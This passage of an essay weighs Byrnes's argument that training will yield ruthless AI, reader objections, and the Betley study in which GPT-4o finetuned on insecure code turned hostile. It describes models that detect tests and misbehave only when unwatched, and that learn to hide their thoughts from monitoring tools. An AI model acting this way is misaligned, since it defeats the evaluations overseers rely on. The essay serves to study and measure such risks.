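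We can split the forecast into four steps: superintelligence will need search, search will produce ruthless agents unless they have special rewards, nobody will find those rewards in time, and people will build the machines anyway. Byrnes puts the chance of catastrophe well above 50%. To reach even 50% from these four steps alone, their probabilities would need to average about 84%, each given the earlier steps, because 0.84^4 is about 0.5. The second step has the most evidence, since researchers have collected many cases like the five-in-a-row program, while the third concerns research that hasn't happened yet.

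Byrnes considers this argument, about training, the strongest of his arguments for expecting ruthless AI, ahead of the argument that competition between AI systems will reward ruthlessness. He says that none of them is an airtight proof, and that the argument about training doesn't fully apply to today's language models.

### Replies to Byrnes

One reader of the February essay asked how Byrnes knew that imitation and search were the only two options. The reader suggested that a language model could think about a problem for a long time, train its successor on the conclusions, and repeat. Byrnes answered that mistakes would build up too, so that after many rounds the system would be confidently wrong. The reader replied that a better successor might notice the mistakes it had inherited. Neither could prove the point, but developers can test the method.

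Another objection is that people, by Byrnes's own account, pursue goals without being ruthless, so a model that imitates them might learn to do the same. It could stay that way while learning from results, particularly if developers kept training its character along the way. One commenter thought it more than 50% likely that this would produce "nice AIs".

Byrnes replied that character training works only because the model has already learned from human writing, in which people who promise to be honest usually are. If those people had always gone on to lie, training a model to describe itself as honest would produce a liar. He expects the influence of human writing to weaken as a system learns more that no human wrote. He may be right about a system that spends the equivalent of centuries inventing new sciences, but the commenter could be right about everything before that. Byrnes also thinks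 language models will never reach that stage, though predictions about what they can't do have often failed quickly.

A third reader argued that someone who only pretended to care about their friends would probably fail in the long run, because people are good at reading one another. Human ancestors faced pressure to seem like good allies, and many became good allies. Developers could apply similar pressure to machines, which they can inspect far more closely than anyone can inspect a friend. Byrnes answered that evolution could alter the innate rewards, whereas AI developers normally write the reward and leave it fixed. A clever machine could also work out when people were watching. If developers trained it against a tool that reads its thoughts, it might learn to hide them.

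Another commenter pointed out that Deep Blue, the chess computer, wouldn't have sacrificed a pawn to save humanity, but wouldn't have bribed a judge either, because its calculations covered only the chessboard. Byrnes agrees that narrow systems can be both ruthless and harmless, but he expects companies to build broader ones because they would be worth far more.

Byrnes also doubts that laws and markets would restrain ruthless machines once they could manage without people. He answers the suggestion that groups of kind machines would outcompete groups of treacherous ones by saying that somebody would first have to build a kind machine. Machines might also cooperate with one another without kindness, by copying themselves or enforcing contracts, and still be indifferent to us.

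Much of this dispute is about how long the influence of human writing will last. One commenter asked whether Byrnes would change his mind if models stayed friendly once reinforcement learning dominated their training. He said that would depend on whether reinforcement learning had diluted the effects of human writing until they no longer mattered, not on how much computing power was spent on it. This makes his forecast difficult to test early, but researchers can at least measure how behaviour changes during training.

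### What trained systems have done

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied computer code with security flaws and didn't mention them. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, about 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected and about 6% of the time on a wider set. The original model gave no such answers. The effect did not appear when the user in the training examples asked for similar code to use in a lesson on security. *Nature* published a later version of the research in 2026, with rates as high as 50% in some models.

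This shows that narrow training can change a model's behaviour broadly, in a direction nobody requested. It weakens Bostrom's first method of prediction, because what designers want is a poor guide to a model's behaviour if they don't know what their training will do. The same model's rate of misbehaviour was 20% on one set of questions and 6% on another, so a single rate means little unless the questions are reported with it.

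A falling rate of misbehaviour can also mislead if models get better at recognising tests. Suppose a model misbehaves in 40% of the runs it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 10% of runs, it will misbehave in 36% of all runs. A newer model that suspects a test in 60% of runs will misbehave in only 16%, even if it is just as likely to misbehave when it takes the situation to be real. Counting only the runs where a model doesn't mention a test would help, but the model might suspect one without saying so.

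### Running the process again

Developers can retrain a model with one condition changed to see whether it still turns out kind, which nobody can do with human evolution. When Betley and colleagues changed the apparent purpose of the flawed code in the training data, the model's hostility disappeared. That result is much better evidence about causes than any number of similar cases. Researchers can also compare the same model at different points in its training, or put it in the same situation many times, which is impossible with a person, who would remember the last attempt.

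Repetition also lets researchers put an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. After a thousand runs without misbehaviour, we could be 95% confident that the rate was below about 0.3%. A model at that limit would still misbehave about 30,000 times in ten million similar tasks.

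The calculation assumes that the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, and a model that recognises tests may not. It also applies only to the model and kind of task tested. Someone who put Betley's questions to the original GPT-4o and found no hostile answers would have been wrong to expect the same after the model was trained on 6,000 more examples.
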